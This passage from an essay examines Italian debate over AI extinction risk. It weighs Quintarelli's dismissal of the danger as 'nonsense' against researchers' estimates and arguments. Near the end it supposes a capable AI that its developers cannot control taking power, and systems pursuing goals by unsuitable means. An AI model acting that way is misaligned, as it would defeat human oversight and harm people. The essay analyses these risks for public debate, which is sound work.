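These conditions are stricter than the standards the group cites. It refers to keeping a human "in the loop", where a person approves each action, and "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Final human approval is compatible only with the first, and requiring it would seriously restrict defence against missiles, where the operator may have only seconds. A defensive purpose is also hard to verify, since armies can use many of the same weapons to attack.

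### "Nonsense"

In its discussion of education, the group distinguishes teaching people to deal sensibly with technology from teaching them how it works. It attributes abuse of technology to a lack of the first, and the spread of "allarmismi catastrofici" (catastrophic alarmism) to a lack of the second. It doesn't specify which alarms it means. They might be forecasts of mass unemployment, so the sentence isn't necessarily about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale.

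Seven years later, Quintarelli left less doubt about his view. The subject was in the Italian news because a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fearing that AI would go out of control and destroy humanity. La Provincia Unica TV's *Intelligenza artificiale ma soltanto all'italiana* (2026) described the great stir his departure caused. La Stampa's *L'IA corre troppo, l'allarme dei suoi creatori* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also openly asked for slower development of the most advanced models.

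In September 2026 Quintarelli was presenting his new book. On 18 September the news agency ANSA reported his view that alarmism about AI is unjustified, that the future is not written and that things will probably happen more slowly than we expect (Zazoom reproduces the opening of the report). The next day Martini (2026), in *L'IA sterminerà l'umanità?*, reported from the Pordenonelegge festival that Quintarelli had called the extermination of humanity by AI "una sciocchezza" (nonsense). He thinks the problem is people who hand over decisions without considering values and responsibility.

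That is close to the obligation of control from 2019, so he has been consistent. But an unwritten future could bring disaster as well as a good outcome, and slower change may only postpone the disaster. Only the word "nonsense" rules out extinction, and neither of those remarks supports that claim well enough.

Quintarelli's new book with Emil Abirascid, *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale*, is mainly about how much of the change promised from AI rests on abilities that already exist, how much on uncertain developments, and how much only on share prices. This account relies on a summary, *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale e il futuro del potere tecnologico* (Filacchioni, 2026), written for *Il Primato Nazionale*, a far-right publication with its own interest in technological sovereignty, so the emphasis may not be the authors'. According to the summary, a technology can succeed even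 if the companies that sell it fail. Railways went on carrying goods after speculative railway companies failed, and the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash. Quintarelli doesn't treat AI as a passing fashion. He thinks it differs from earlier enthusiasms because it can become part of decisions and production.

This is a sensible way to think about investment, but it isn't very reassuring about catastrophe, because if the technology can survive the failure of its companies, its dangers can too. A crash would probably slow progress for a while by cutting the money for chips and data centres. That would support Quintarelli's view of the pace, but it wouldn't show where the progress leads.

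### Fear among people who know the technology

Whatever alarms the group meant in 2019, a lack of instruction can't explain the fear of catastrophe in general. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reports his personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%. He also considers current models low-risk, so his estimate depends almost entirely on models that don't exist yet.

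Informed people had this fear in 2019 too. Many AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. The principles were one of the eight documents the group took into account.

None of this shows that Hubinger's figure is right. It is a judgement, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. People who worry about AI are also more likely to choose careers in AI safety, so estimates from that field aren't a neutral sample of expert opinion. Companies may gain when the public believes their products are immensely powerful, though this hardly explains why Coxon left his job. Still, given these estimates, anyone who calls the danger nonsense has to explain where the researchers go wrong, and better instruction in how the models work is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

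### The premises in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what AI can do. Quintarelli (2025) wrote on his blog that the benchmarks developers use to compare models are generally uninformative, often gamed and sometimes manipulated. He has a point about multiple-choice quizzes, but a working program or a formally checked proof is harder to dismiss. Cristianini (2026), in *Sovrumano*, starts from the premise that AI is reaching human performance in many cognitive tasks at which people excel, and asks what lies beyond it. On the Nexa mailing list, a member who signs as Beppe (2026) refused to endorse an open letter calling for a "realistic vision" of AI. He accepted that the systems work differently from our brains but didn't think this was necessarily a defect, since what counts is whether they can do the tasks we give them. This applies to dangerous tasks too, since a system that could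 help make a weapon would not be safer because it lacked real understanding.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan come closest to Quintarelli's view of how fast AI will affect society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' abilities. Hospitals have to change their procedures, and courts their rules, before a new model makes much difference there. But they also expect abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They want institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position supports "more slowly than we expect" much better than "nonsense".

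Slow adoption also protects against some dangers more than others. If the harm comes from thousands of offices handing decisions to AI, every office that hesitates reduces it. If it comes from one very capable system that its developers can't control, or from one group that misuses it, everyone else's caution may not help much. How much slow adoption helps therefore depends a good deal on whether people have to hand over power for AI to do great harm, as Quintarelli's diagnosis suggests, or whether a system could take it. Quintarelli and colleagues raise a small version of the second worry in the ethics paper when they ask, under security, for systems whose design gives them no incentive to reach their goals by unsuitable means. They were probably thinking of ordinary software, but researchers who fear catastrophe worry about the same fault in a much more capable system.

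People who take the danger seriously still disagree about what to do. Bassini (2026), in *Se l'Ai fa paura la soluzione non è fermarla*, considers the concerns well founded but argues that slowing down and regulatory anxiety won't resolve the uncertainty, and looks to ethics and law instead. Delay alone won't resolve it, but it could give researchers time for tests that might. For such cases, the 2019 paper recommends collecting scenarios of what could go wrong, sorting them into classes of risk and reassessing them periodically, as companies do for computer security. Its own scenarios include biased training data, deliberately corrupted data and inputs designed to fool a model. Loss of control over an AI system isn't among them, but someone following the procedure could add it, estimate its probability and revise the estimate as the models change.
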